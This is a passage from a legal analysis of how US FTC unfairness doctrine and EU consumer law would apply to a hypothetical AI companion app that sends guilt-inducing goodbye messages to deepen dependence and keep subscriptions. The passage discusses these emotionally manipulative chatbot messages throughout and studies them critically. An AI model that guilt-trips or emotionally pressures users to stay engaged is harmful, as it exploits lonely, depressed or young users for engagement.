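| Tool | What it gives the user | Effect on the FTC's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is an AI | A fact that most users already know | Very little |
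| Prominent warning that the messages can increase dependence | A reason to expect the harm | Weakens it, especially if the user can act on the warning |
| Break reminder | A prompt to notice a long session | Limited, because the guilt-inducing message may still follow when the user takes the break |
| Setting that turns the messages off | A way to keep the companion without the risk | Weakens it considerably if users know about the setting |
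| Exit button that ends the chat or account with no reply | A way to leave without pressure | Weakens it considerably for people who use the button |

The earlier cases suggest that courts would look at how well these tools work. Orkin's exceptions did not count because customers had not heard of them, so a setting hidden three menus deep would probably not count either. Neovi printed warnings on its cheques and tried to verify accounts, but the warnings did not help the people whose money was missing, and the verification had loopholes. Amazon mentioned in-app purchasing on its pages, but according to the FTC's summary of the ruling, the words were smaller than the surrounding text and did not look like a link.

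The company could settle much of the argument with another randomised test that offers the tools to some of the users who receive the messages. If the increase in dependence fell from 0.4 to 0.1 percentage points, the number of extra dependent users across the app would fall from 8,000 to 2,000, and the company could reasonably say that most people had a way to protect themselves. If it stayed at 0.4, the tools would be giving users little or no protection. A general warning is also less informative when the app behaves differently with each user.

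### Which benefits count

The third part of the test compares the same app with and without the challenged messages. A company will usually prefer to compare its companion with no companion at all, because then all the comfort the companion provides counts as a benefit.

The commissioners disagreed about this in the Apple case. Joshua Wright, who dissented, concluded that the harm was relatively small after comparing tens of thousands of complaints with about fifty billion app downloads, and a hypothetical $325 million of harm with Apple's much larger sales. Ohlhausen, who voted for the settlement, replied that the statute requires the FTC to weigh the effects of a particular "act or practice", and that Apple's practice was failing to disclose the window. She argued that the only benefit of that practice was what Apple and its customers saved by not having a notice. She also argued that counting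 a company's whole product line would favour large companies, since they would always have more benefits to weigh against the same harm.

Ohlhausen has the better reading of the statute, and *International Harvester* supports her. In that case the commissioners weighed the burns against the $2.8 million that the company eventually spent on warning its customers (about $233,000 for each of the twelve people killed or hurt), not against the usefulness of tractors. But Wright reasonably argued that a design choice can help many people slightly while harming a few. The FTC has to count those small benefits when they come from the practice itself. Apple settled, so no court ruled on the disagreement.

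The FTC doesn't always have to quantify harms and benefits. In a 1993 report that Ohlhausen quotes, a Senate committee wrote that quantifying them would often be unnecessary and sometimes impossible, but that the FTC must gather and consider "reasonably available evidence". In Neovi, the FTC relied on an expert who explained that banks offered similar services more cheaply and securely. The company answered with a short statement by one of its executives, which the court dismissed as self-serving. A companion company would need better evidence of benefit than a manager's belief that users like a companion to say it misses them.

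A message such as "I'll be sad without you" could make some users feel valued, and those who stay because of it may have a comforting conversation. The FTC should count that comfort as a benefit, but the company could keep most of it by making such messages optional. The court in the Amazon case similarly noted that customers could have a smooth experience and still consent before being charged.

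The 1980 statement also requires the FTC to consider the costs of a remedy, including reduced incentives to innovate. One risk that usually gets too little attention is that if the FTC builds a case on a company's own test, other companies may stop measuring dependence. An order that gave credit for testing and fixing problems would reduce that risk.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is likely to take the innovation argument seriously. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in the case of Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to create fake reviews. Ferguson warned that punishing the developer of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it could discourage innovation. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. A companion company has a weaker objection than Rytr did, because its own product sends the messages and an order against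 them would leave its other features alone.

The effect on competition probably favours the FTC. Guilt-inducing messages keep users away from rival apps for reasons unrelated to quality, so removing these messages should help rivals that offer a better companion. An order against one company could still put it at a disadvantage if its competitors kept sending such messages.

### Public policy and the state chatbot laws

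Under the 1964 test, the FTC could treat a violation of public policy as a separate sign of unfairness. In 1978 it proposed banning television adverts to young children, among other restrictions. The *Washington Post* called the agency a "national nanny", and Congress refused to fund it, forcing it to close briefly. Congress later changed the test so that public policy could serve only as supporting evidence, as it does today. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies the same label to the FTC's interest in chatbots, so a regulator who relied mainly on moral disapproval of AI companions would invite the same criticism.

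New state chatbot laws could still help confirm that legislators regard the harm as real. By June 2026, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, including California, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado, and more than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots (MLex, 2026). California's law also lets individuals sue, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

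The FTC said in 1980 that a policy should appear in formal sources, such as statutes or court decisions, and should be "widely shared" rather than the isolated decision of one state. Seven states, including both Republican and Democratic ones, are more than an isolated decision but a small minority. Bills that have not passed are weak evidence of a policy. The restrictions also mostly concern children, self-harm and sexual content. They would support a case about a companion that encouraged a teenager to self-harm, but would give very little support to one about adults who receive guilt-inducing messages when they log off. A company could argue that legislators who restricted chatbots for minors had chosen not to restrict them for adults.

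The FTC has made this evidence harder to use. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI and consumer law, warning that companies which "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the proposal is aimed at responses that reflect "ideological objectives", so it need not apply to rules that protect users from self-harm. But a company could ask why the FTC trusts a state's judgement about one kind of chatbot output and not another.

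Ferguson is in no hurry to bring such a case. He told MLex that he did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement", and expected to publish the FTC's study of companion chatbots in 2027.

### Weighing the invented app's messages

The company's test allows a rough calculation. Let *b* be the average monthly benefit of the messages to a user, *h* the monthly harm to each person they make dependent, and *s* the monthly loss on each subscription they cause someone to keep. The benefits outweigh the injury only if:

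b > 0.004h + 0.01s

The two numbers are the differences in dependence and subscriptions between the test's groups. Suppose that a month of dependence is as bad as losing $250, and that the extra subscriptions are worth nothing to the people who pay for them, so *s* is the full $15. The messages would then have to be worth more than $1.15 a month to the average user, or $2.3 million across the app. The $250 is only an illustration. If dependence were half as bad, the messages would still have to be worth more than 65 cents a month to the average user.

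It is hard to see where such a benefit would come from. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read an emotional-neglect message were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral farewell. The company's extra revenue of $300,000 a month is not in itself a benefit to consumers or competition. Even if the company spent all of it on improving the app, and each dollar gave users a dollar of benefit, it would be worth only 15 cents per user. That would offset the loss on the subscriptions but not the dependence.

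Redesign would cost little, since the company has already run the app without the messages for 100,000 people. The FTC would probably win on whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Its case is weaker on whether users could avoid the harm. There, it should emphasise that the company learned of the risk from its own test and kept sending the messages without telling anyone, because a judge is less likely to blame users for missing a danger the company knew about and didn't disclose.

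### When the regulator challenges warmth itself

Now suppose the company had instead compared its usual affectionate companion with a polite but distant version, and the affectionate one had increased dependence by the same 0.4 points. The case would be much harder, even though the injury would be identical.

Users would have more reason to expect affection, because it is apparent from the first conversation and the company advertises it. They might still not foresee becoming dependent, so the FTC could argue that they couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. But it could no longer say that the company had added an unwelcome pressure to a product people chose for other reasons.

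Weighing harm against benefits would go worse for the FTC here. It would still compare the same app with and without the practice, but removing the practice would now remove most of the app's comfort. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel more understood, and other experiments have found short-term relief from loneliness. With *h* at $250 and no effect on subscriptions, affection would need to be worth only $1 a month to the average user to outweigh the harm. People who downloaded the app for affection would probably value it at more than that. The FTC would have to show that dependence was far more common or far more damaging than in the company's test.

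A narrower challenge might succeed if the company had made an already warm companion more intense. The relevant benefit would then be only what the extra intensity added. That could be small, since the warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their initial advantage in appeal within a month. But attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making the companion even warmer might not have increased dependence either. The FTC would need a direct comparison showing that the more intense version made more people dependent without making users noticeably happier.

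## The EU test: the average consumer and the decision that must be affected

Under Article 5(2) of the UCPD, a European authority that challenges the guilt-inducing messages has to prove that they are a commercial practice, that they are contrary to professional diligence, and that they materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour or are likely to. It doesn't have to prove an injury or weigh harm against benefits. The distortion condition causes most of the difficulty in a case about dependence, because it concerns what people buy and keep paying for, and because the average consumer, a legal benchmark, may react differently from the app's most affected users.

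### A message as a commercial practice

A message to someone who is cancelling a subscription is plainly a commercial practice. A message to someone who is only going to bed is arguably one too, though the company might say it is part of the product, like a line of dialogue in a game, and not a way of selling it. The directive also covers practices connected with supplying a product, and the company measured the messages' effect on subscriptions, which suggests it saw them as a way to keep customers.

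The directive can apply even though the model may word the message differently for each user. Duivenvoorde (2023) points out in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing* that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, has confirmed that the directive covers one-to-one practices. In that case, the cable company UPC told a Hungarian customer the wrong end date for his contract, so he paid for longer than he had intended.

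### Professional diligence

The company could argue that the messages are normal in its industry, since most of the apps De Freitas and colleagues audited sent similar ones. But the directive refers to *honest* market practice "and/or" good faith, so an authority can rely on good faith even if most competitors behave badly.

The company's knowledge is better evidence. It kept sending the messages after its own test had shown that they increased dependence, which helps an authority show what a careful trader would have done differently.

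Psychological harm can therefore play a part in the case even though the directive protects economic interests. The definition of professional diligence refers to care "towards consumers" and does not mention their economic interests. The company would answer that the rest of the directive is about economic interests, so the care must be too. The authority's reading fits the words better, but resting the whole case on it would be unwise.

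Industry codes and mandatory sector rules can also help establish what diligence requires. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, wants a more demanding standard, and its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) recommends including "fairness by design and by default". A company might then have to check for effects like dependence before releasing a feature, while the present wording leaves open whether it must.

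An authority that proves a practice misleading or aggressive does not also have to prove a lack of diligence. Duivenvoorde calls the general clause "notoriously vague" and a "safety net" for practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. The sensible course is to plead the messages as aggressive and add the general clause in case a court finds the pressure too mild to count as aggressive.

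### Psychological harm without an economic effect

Article 1 of the European Union's directive protects only consumers' economic interests, a limit that matters most for people who don't pay. Suppose a user of the free version becomes dependent because of the messages, loses touch with friends and never spends anything. The FTC could count that person among the injured, but a European authority could not rely on the dependence and would have to identify some economic decision that the messages changed.

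Conversely, Article 5(2) could apply to messages that did no psychological damage but kept people paying for a companion they had meant to give up.

A recital to the directive also allows national governments to restrict commercial practices on health and safety grounds, wherever the trader is based, and gives alcohol and tobacco as examples. A country that regarded dependence on chatbots as a health problem could therefore try to regulate the messages directly, but it would need to pass a new law and defend it as a genuine health measure.

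The DFA proposal would keep the limit. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission mentions risks to consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing" alongside their economic interests. But the proposal retains the general clause, and an authority relying on that clause would still have to prove an effect on economic behaviour.

### Which decisions count

The leading case on transactional decisions arose from an Italian supermarket promotion in March 2008 that offered a laptop at a reduced price. A customer went to the shop in Trento during the promotion, found no laptop and complained to the Italian competition authority, which fined two companies. Italy's Council of State then asked the CJEU whether false information alone was enough to make a practice misleading. The Italian and German versions of the directive seemed to differ from the English and French on this point.

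In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU held that a practice containing false information is misleading only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. But the court defined such decisions broadly, to include any decision "directly related" to whether to buy a product, such as entering the shop.

By the same reasoning, a user who taps on an offer to upgrade has made a transactional decision, even if they don't buy anything. Staying in a conversation is harder to classify because, unlike entering a shop, it may not be a step towards a purchase. A subscriber who chats for another minute has already paid and may have no plans to pay more.

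The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD interprets "transactional decision" broadly, to include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, which can result when a trader captures a consumer's attention. The guidance does not bind courts, but Sibony and colleagues report that Article 3(3) of the DFA proposal would write this interpretation into law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, turning the guidance into binding rules is part of the official case for the DFA. The Commission also seems to regard lost time as an economic matter. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

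A company can fairly object that the directive's limit to economic interests means very little if every extra minute is an economic decision. A television series that ends each episode on a cliffhanger also keeps people watching. Part of this objection fails because of the directive's other conditions, since a cliffhanger is not contrary to professional diligence and does not stop viewers from making an informed choice. Treating every extra minute as an economic decision is also easier to defend for a free app that earns advertising money from that time than for an app whose subscribers pay $15 however long they chat.

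| What the user decides after a guilt-inducing message | Is it a transactional decision under the UCPD? | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a paid subscription | Yes, even if the user simply does nothing | 1 percentage point more subscriptions in the company's test |
| To upgrade or buy an extra feature | Yes | None; the company's test did not measure it |
| To look at an upgrade offer | Probably, by analogy with entering a shop | None |
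| To keep a free account | Probably, as a decision to retain a product | None |
| To stay in the conversation | Arguable; the guidance supports it and the DFA would settle it | 42 seconds against 16 after a neutral farewell, in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment |

An authority that brings the case in 2026 should therefore base its main argument on subscriptions and plead longer conversations as an alternative. If the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) became law with Article 3(3) unchanged, the argument about longer conversations would become much more useful, especially for users of the free version. The authority would still have to show that the messages impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision about staying in the conversation.

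### The average consumer in court

The CJEU developed the concept of the average consumer in cases about labels and advertising. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in their paper *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace it to a 1979 judgment in which the court preferred informing consumers to banning products. The present wording comes from *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a German case about eggs sold as "six-grain" although the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The CJEU told the national court to consider the expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect".

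The UCPD adopted this wording in recital 18 and added that courts should take account of "social, cultural and linguistic factors". A practice is not unfair just because it would sway someone unusually naive, but the CJEU has never required consumers to be perfectly careful. It has accepted that people pay more attention to some kinds of goods than to others, and that an offer can mislead by emphasising one detail too heavily, even if it contains all the information.

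*Compass Banca* (2024) tested how far this realism goes. Compass, an Italian bank, had customers sign for a loan and for optional insurance at the same time, although the insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority argued that this made the two look like a single package, an example of framing bias. It wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. Compass thought this disproportionate and offered other commitments, but the authority rejected them and fined the bank €4.7 million.

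When the bank appealed, the Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. It also asked whether, if so, the concept should change to reflect bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited attention and predictable errors.

The CJEU kept the definition but said it allows for cognitive biases, because a reasonably observant person can still have them. Hinrichs and De Hert explain that the court treats biases as one of many constraints on people's decisions. However, the distortion of a consumer's decision must be "duly established" in "the particular circumstances of a specific situation", so an authority cannot just name a bias and assume it had an effect. The court also found that offering a loan and insurance together was not aggressive in itself, though Lewis Silkin's *European court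 considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) adds that the framing could still be misleading in some circumstances.

Commentators disagree somewhat about how much the ruling changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of it and partly criticises it, and thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a "very cautious adaptation" with a rather high threshold. For a companion case, the threshold is probably the more important part. A court might not call guilt a cognitive bias, because it is an emotion, but "one of many constraints" is broad enough to include it. The authority's main task is to prove that guilt, or whatever else the messages provoke, changed what ordinary users did.

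### Would a guilt-inducing goodbye move a circumspect adult?

The company's best argument is that the average user evidently ignored the messages, since in its own test only 1 user in 100 kept a subscription because of them.

That percentage is too low because it includes people whose decision to pay the messages could not have influenced. Someone on the free version has no subscription to cancel, and a contented subscriber would have kept paying anyway. Article 5(2) refers to the average consumer whom the practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed". An authority can argue that, for the decision to keep paying, this means subscribers who are trying to leave.

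The result then depends on how many such people there were. If 5,000 of every 100,000 users would have cancelled during the three months without the messages, the messages kept 1,000 of them, or one in five. If 20,000 would have cancelled, the messages kept one in twenty. Both shares are minimums, because the messages may also have driven some subscribers away, and the test recorded only the net effect.

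The average consumer test is not statistical, so the company would not win merely because four out of five people left regardless. A court could find that a message which holds back a fifth of the people trying to leave is likely to affect a reasonably circumspect person. It would be much less likely to find this if the message held back one in twenty.

Other evidence is mixed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was moved by a companion he knew to be virtual, which suggests that a well-informed person can still be affected. The repeated goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment also look like ordinary politeness, which a circumspect adult is as likely to show as anyone.

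Yet in the same research, emotional-neglect messages made readers more inclined to quit the app, and guilt did not explain why participants kept talking. A company could reasonably conclude that ordinary adults find such messages annoying and leave. But these people had no history with the chatbot, which weakens that conclusion. The company's test included its own users, some of whom had presumably been talking to the chatbot for months, and the messages increased subscriptions among them overall.

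The authority must also show that the messages appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an *informed* decision. Subscribers know the price but not the risk of dependence, which is relevant to whether the subscription is worth keeping. In *Compass Banca*, the court also accepted that a person who has the facts may still be unable to use them properly. The directive permits incentives that influence people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so the company could still offer departing subscribers a discount.

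On balance, the authority has a reasonable case if the messages led a substantial share of the people trying to cancel to stay. If very few stayed because of the messages, the authority would do better to argue that the messages affected a vulnerable group or amounted to undue influence.

### Evidence that courts and authorities can use

National courts can decide how the average consumer would react without expert evidence. In *Gut Springenheide*, the CJEU also allowed a court that finds the question particularly difficult to commission a survey or an expert's report, if national law permits. The court uses the results as guidance and is not bound by any percentage.

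After *Compass Banca*, the company's randomised test is the best evidence an authority could get. It compares real users in the situation at issue, and it measures whether they kept paying. An authority in France or Poland should still ask where those users lived. If they were all Americans, the company could use recital 18 to argue that people in another culture respond differently to a reproachful goodbye. The authority could best answer that argument with results from its own country, even if the margin of error were wider.

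A survey asking people whether a message would make them stay is weaker evidence, because people may not recognise what influences them. Complaints have a similar weakness, since subscribers who stayed out of guilt may not think anything unfair happened to them.

If the company had not run a test, the authority could commission an experiment, but it would have to choose the participants carefully. If 80% of all users normally keep their subscriptions, detecting a rise to 81% would take about 24,600 people per group. An experiment limited to people who have already pressed "cancel" would need only about 200 per group if the messages reduced the share who go on to cancel from 90% to 80%. The participants would need to have used the companion for some time and be paying with their own money, or the company would dismiss them as unfamiliar with the product.

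The company may make factual claims, for example that users enjoy the messages or that the messages do not affect cancellations. Article 12 of the UCPD lets a court or authority require evidence for such claims and treat them as inaccurate if the company does not provide it. The directive leaves the burden of proof to national law, so Article 12 does not itself require the company to prove that its practice is fair. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a proposal to reverse the burden where consumers would face disproportionate difficulty, on the grounds that outsiders often cannot see how algorithms work. This reversal would help most against a company that had never tested its messages, including one that had deliberately avoided testing them.

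### Criticism of the benchmark, and its defence

Many scholars think the average consumer is the wrong benchmark for digital products. Duivenvoorde argues that it suits mass advertising, where everyone sees the same claim and a court can ask how a typical reader would understand it. The UCPD protects consumers mainly by making sure they get correct information, and he says its ban on aggressive practices is essentially limited to blatant violations of their autonomy. Personalised marketing can work more subtly, by finding the moments when a normally careful person is not being careful. This problem is especially serious with a companion, because users may tell it when those moments are.

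BEUC wants the legal definition of the average consumer changed to reflect the potential vulnerability of all consumers online. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, replies that this would create vague standards and upset settled principles of EU law. It also argues that existing laws already deal with manipulative and addictive design.

The industry is right that companies need to know in advance what they may do. A fixed benchmark helps, since a business cannot design one message for the most trusting user and another for the most sceptical. But the benchmark is less predictable than this defence implies, because it depends on each court's idea of a typical reaction. Hinrichs and De Hert also expect national courts to differ over when an authority has "duly established" that a bias distorted behaviour. A court in one country might accept the one-in-five result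 that a court in another rejected.

A better defence of the benchmark is that it treats adults as capable of running their own lives. If the law judged every practice by its effect on the most suggestible person, an authority could ban affectionate companions for everyone, including the many people who enjoy them without difficulty. This is a good reason not to redefine every consumer as vulnerable, but it does little to justify protecting the guilt-inducing messages, because an adult who can decide when to leave loses nothing if the companion just says goodnight.

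## The EU test for vulnerable consumers and undue influence

The UCPD uses the average consumer as its benchmark by default, but an authority does not always have to show that guilt-inducing messages would sway an ordinary adult. Article 5(3) lets a court judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group instead, so its application depends mainly on who the users are. Articles 8 and 9 prohibit aggressive practices, including those that work through undue influence, and their application depends on how the company treats users.

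### What Article 5(3) requires

A court can use the benchmark of a vulnerable group only if four conditions hold:

1. The practice affects a "clearly identifiable group" of consumers.
2. Members of the group are particularly vulnerable to the practice, or to the product, because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.
3. The trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.
4. The practice is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of that group only.

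The court then asks how the average member of the group would react. The authority still has to prove the rest of its case, including that the practice changed a transactional decision.

The first condition allows a group to have imprecise boundaries. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, points out that nobody can say exactly when childhood ends or old age begins. Members of the group must still share some objective feature. In her view, an educated, healthy adult who trusts people too much does not qualify, although "credulity" seems to describe such a person.

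The vulnerability must also make people more susceptible to the practice or product. Someone with a heart condition is physically infirm, but that is no reason to think a reproachful chatbot affects them more than it affects others.

Foreseeability protects traders from liability for reactions that no careful business could have predicted. It does not require intent. Ondrejová writes that a practice can meet the test even if it reaches vulnerable people by accident.

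Read literally, the word "only" in the fourth condition would let the company escape Article 5(3) by showing that its messages work on everyone. But the company would then concede much of the case under the average consumer test, so an authority should plead the two benchmarks as alternatives.

### Groups that a company targets

Article 5(2)(b) contains a separate rule for practices directed at a particular group. The court judges such a practice by its effect on the average member of that group, whether or not its members are vulnerable. For instance, it would judge an advert aimed at anglers by its effect on the average angler.

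A 2026 report on companion chatbots by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC describes Article 5(3) as applying when companies direct unfair practices towards vulnerable people. Ondrejová's reading fits the text better, because Article 5(3) refers to a practice's likely effect and the word "directed" appears in Article 5(2)(b). The difference matters for AI companions because a company may send the same message to all its users and still foresee that it will affect depressed users most.

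### Teenagers

Teenagers are the easiest group to fit into Article 5(3), because it lists age as a source of vulnerability. The European Commission gives children as its example of vulnerable consumers, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends extending the UCPD's approach to minors across consumer law. Ondrejová gives an example close to companionship, a mobile phone advert suggesting that a loyalty programme will help young people make and keep friends.

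The invented app is for adults, so an authority would first need evidence that minors use it. A declared age limit would not prove that they don't. When testers from SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC declared an age below the limit, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI blocked the sign-up but then accepted the same email address with a higher age. Both chatbots also largely ignored later hints that the user was younger than declared. A company whose product behaves this way would struggle to argue that it could not foresee teenage users.

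The authority would still have to identify an economic decision. The proposed EU KIDS Act would avoid that problem. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), the Act would require companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", with no reference to purchases.

### People with depression

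Depression counts as a mental infirmity, and Ondrejová lists it by name. It could plausibly make these messages more effective, because excessive guilt is a recognised symptom. A message that an ordinary user finds irritating might convince a depressed user that they have done something cruel.

That is only a hypothesis, but the company's test could check it. Suppose 10% of users had told their companion about a diagnosis of depression before the test began. If the messages raised the share who kept paying by 6 percentage points in that group and by 0.44 points among everyone else, the overall effect would be the 1 point the company found. With 10,000 such users in each arm of the test, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be at most 1.4 points. This result would support applying Article 5(3) much better than a psychologist's general opinion about depression.

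If the effect were 1 point in both groups, depressed users would not be particularly vulnerable to the practice, and the authority would have to apply the average consumer test instead.

### Bereaved people

"Infirmity" may be broad enough to include grief, even though grief is not an illness. Ondrejová cites a 2015 Czech Supreme Administrative Court decision for the view that people arranging a funeral usually have a seriously impaired ability to make decisions. She treats bereavement as a weakness in a broader sense, alongside medical conditions.

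A funeral customer has to buy within days, but a bereaved person may talk to an AI companion for a year, so the authority would need to say how long the vulnerability lasts. A court might be reluctant to treat every bereaved user as infirm indefinitely. Foreseeability is easier to prove if the user has told the companion about the death and the app has stored that information.

### Lonely adults

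Loneliness does not fit the list well. Many lonely people are healthy, and users who know that they are talking to software are not obviously credulous. The 2026 report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argues that companies target people's loneliness and their wish to be heard. But it does not name lonely people as a vulnerable group. It names minors, groups that face discrimination and people with mental health problems, and says there may be others. It also finds that the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover loneliness and grief.

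The best argument for treating lonely people as vulnerable under the UCPD comes from *Buet* (1989), a CJEU case on door-to-door sales of educational material that predates the directive. The court accepted that buyers were often people behind in their education who wanted to catch up, and that this made them particularly vulnerable to sellers who promised better job prospects. Lonely people are in a similar position when a company sells friendship, because they badly want what the product promises. But the court was not interpreting the UCPD's list, and its reasoning might make anyone who badly wants a product vulnerable to the company selling it.

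Older people are a partial exception. Ondrejová notes that their frequent loneliness makes them susceptible to frightening claims about burglary. A court could therefore consider loneliness as part of the vulnerability that comes with age, but a lonely 35-year-old could not rely on this argument.

Article 5(2)(b) may allow the authority to assess the messages by how the average lonely adult would respond to them, without calling lonely adults infirm. If the company advertises its companion to people who have nobody to talk to, the authority can argue that its practices are directed at lonely adults. The company would reply that it aimed only its adverts at lonely people and sends the messages to everyone who tries to leave. That reply seems weak if most users came through those adverts, but fairly good if few did.

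### Dependence that the product created

Article 5(3) does not require a vulnerability to exist before the consumer meets the trader. Ondrejová includes people addicted to gambling, alcohol or tobacco among those with an infirmity, and she does not ask how the addiction began. Someone who became addicted on a casino's own machines is as vulnerable to its next offer as someone who was already addicted, and it would be perverse to give the casino a defence because it had caused the addiction.

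Emotional dependence is harder to classify because it isn't a diagnosis. A court might accept failed attempts to cut back and the loss of other activities as signs of mental infirmity, or it might insist on a medical condition. An authority also has to avoid a circular definition of the vulnerable group, such as "users whom the messages influence".

The authority can avoid the circularity by defining the group as users who had passed the company's own dependence threshold before they tried to cancel, and then asking how the messages affected their decision. The threshold makes the group identifiable, and the company's test results make the effect much easier to foresee.

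The existing test can't fully answer that question. Comparing the subscriptions of dependent users in its two groups would be misleading because the group that received the messages includes people the messages made dependent, who may be unusually susceptible. A fair comparison would take users who were already dependent and randomly withhold the messages from half of them. If the test's rates hold across the app, about 40,000 users are dependent, which is enough for such a trial.

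### Vulnerability as a situation

According to Ondrejová, the Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats the listed grounds of vulnerability as "indicative only". The guidance also describes vulnerability as dynamic and situational, so a person can be vulnerable in one setting and not in another. In one of its examples, a trader learns that a teenager is in a fragile mood because of events at home and uses this to time emotional adverts.

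Helberger, Sax, Strycharz and Micklitz go further in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), arguing that digital vulnerability arises from the relationship between a consumer and a system that can observe people, learn what influences them and adapt accordingly. Almost anyone can therefore be vulnerable, and a company may create the weakness it later exploits. The DSA Observatory similarly blames the business incentives behind engagement and "structural asymmetries of power and information" in a 2026 policy brief. In the invented company's test, the messages themselves made some users dependent, which supports the idea that design can produce vulnerability.

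Ondrejová accepts that such vulnerabilities are real but argues that Article 5(3) contains a closed list. The directive fully harmonises national law, so courts and member states may not add grounds, and the guidance is not binding. She would exclude digital vulnerability and financial distress as independent grounds. But she interprets the listed grounds very broadly, so that they cover, for example, the owner of a sick pet, who becomes unusually trusting towards the vet, and someone whose gas boiler fails in winter. Grounds this broad exclude very little, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

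Industry objects for other reasons. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, warns that consumer rules based on categories such as age or health could overlap with data protection law and the Digital Services Act and create legal uncertainty. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention but calls for balance. Such rules do pose a privacy problem, because a company told to protect depressed users might start looking for signs of depression in everyone's chats.

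The situational view describes people more accurately than the list does. In a 2026 court case, though, an authority should present grief or dependence as a form of infirmity and use the guidance as support. Asking a judge to recognise "digital vulnerability" as a new category would invite an appeal. It would also make Article 5(3) almost pointless, since its benchmark is meant for particularly vulnerable people and the new category would cover everyone online.

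### The wording in the Digital Fairness Act

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) of the DFA proposal would replace "mental or physical infirmity" in the list with disability, keep age and credulity, and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took the addition from the existing rules on aggressive practices.

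Bereaved people would benefit most clearly, because a death is a specific misfortune and an authority would no longer have to call grief an infirmity. The change could slightly narrow protection for people with depression. In employment law, the CJEU has treated an illness as a disability only if it causes a long-term limitation, and some depressive episodes last only weeks. The new ground would probably cover a short episode if it were severe, but perhaps not if it were mild.

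| Group | Ground under the UCPD | Main difficulty today | Effect of the DFA wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Age | Showing that minors use the app and that it changed an economic decision | None |
| People with depression | Mental infirmity | Showing that depression increases the messages' effect | Little change; short, mild episodes may lose protection |
| Bereaved people | Infirmity, read broadly | Deciding how long the vulnerability lasts | Newly covered in express terms |
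| Lonely adults | None that fits well | Loneliness is neither an infirmity nor credulity | Covered only if the loneliness is grave enough to impair judgement |

The wording would not cover most lonely adults. "Circumstance" is broad enough to include loneliness, but the loneliness must also impair the person's judgement, which it does not do when someone calmly chooses an app to fill quiet evenings. The wording might better protect people who are already dependent, since dependence could count as a grave circumstance even without a diagnosis.

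The Commission considered a broader protection but left it out. According to Osborne Clarke, the DFA consultation asked whether the law should stop traders from targeting temporary vulnerabilities, such as grief, financial stress or addiction-prone behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data.

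### When pressure becomes aggressive

To prove undue influence under Article 8, an authority must show that the company used a position of power to pressure the user, and that this pressure significantly impaired the user's freedom of choice and was likely to change a transactional decision.

The main EU cases on aggressive practices involve telephone companies. In *Wind Tre* (2018), two Italian operators had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on. The operators charged customers for these services unless they asked to have them turned off, and had not told them this beforehand. The CJEU held that these customers had not freely chosen the services. The operators were therefore demanding payment for something the consumer did not order, which the blacklist bans as aggressive in all circumstances.

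*Wind Tre* shows that a practice can be aggressive without overt hostility. The case is of limited use against the hypothetical app's messages, because the court relied on the blacklist's ban on demanding payment for products consumers did not order, and the app's subscribers did order their subscriptions.

*Orange Polska* (2019) is more helpful because the CJEU explained there that undue influence does not have to be unlawful in itself but must involve active pressure that forces the consumer's will. Customers ordered a phone contract online or by telephone, and a courier brought it to their door and waited while they signed. Poland's consumer authority considered this aggressive, but the CJEU held that the courier's presence was not enough by itself, provided that customers had been able to read the terms beforehand.

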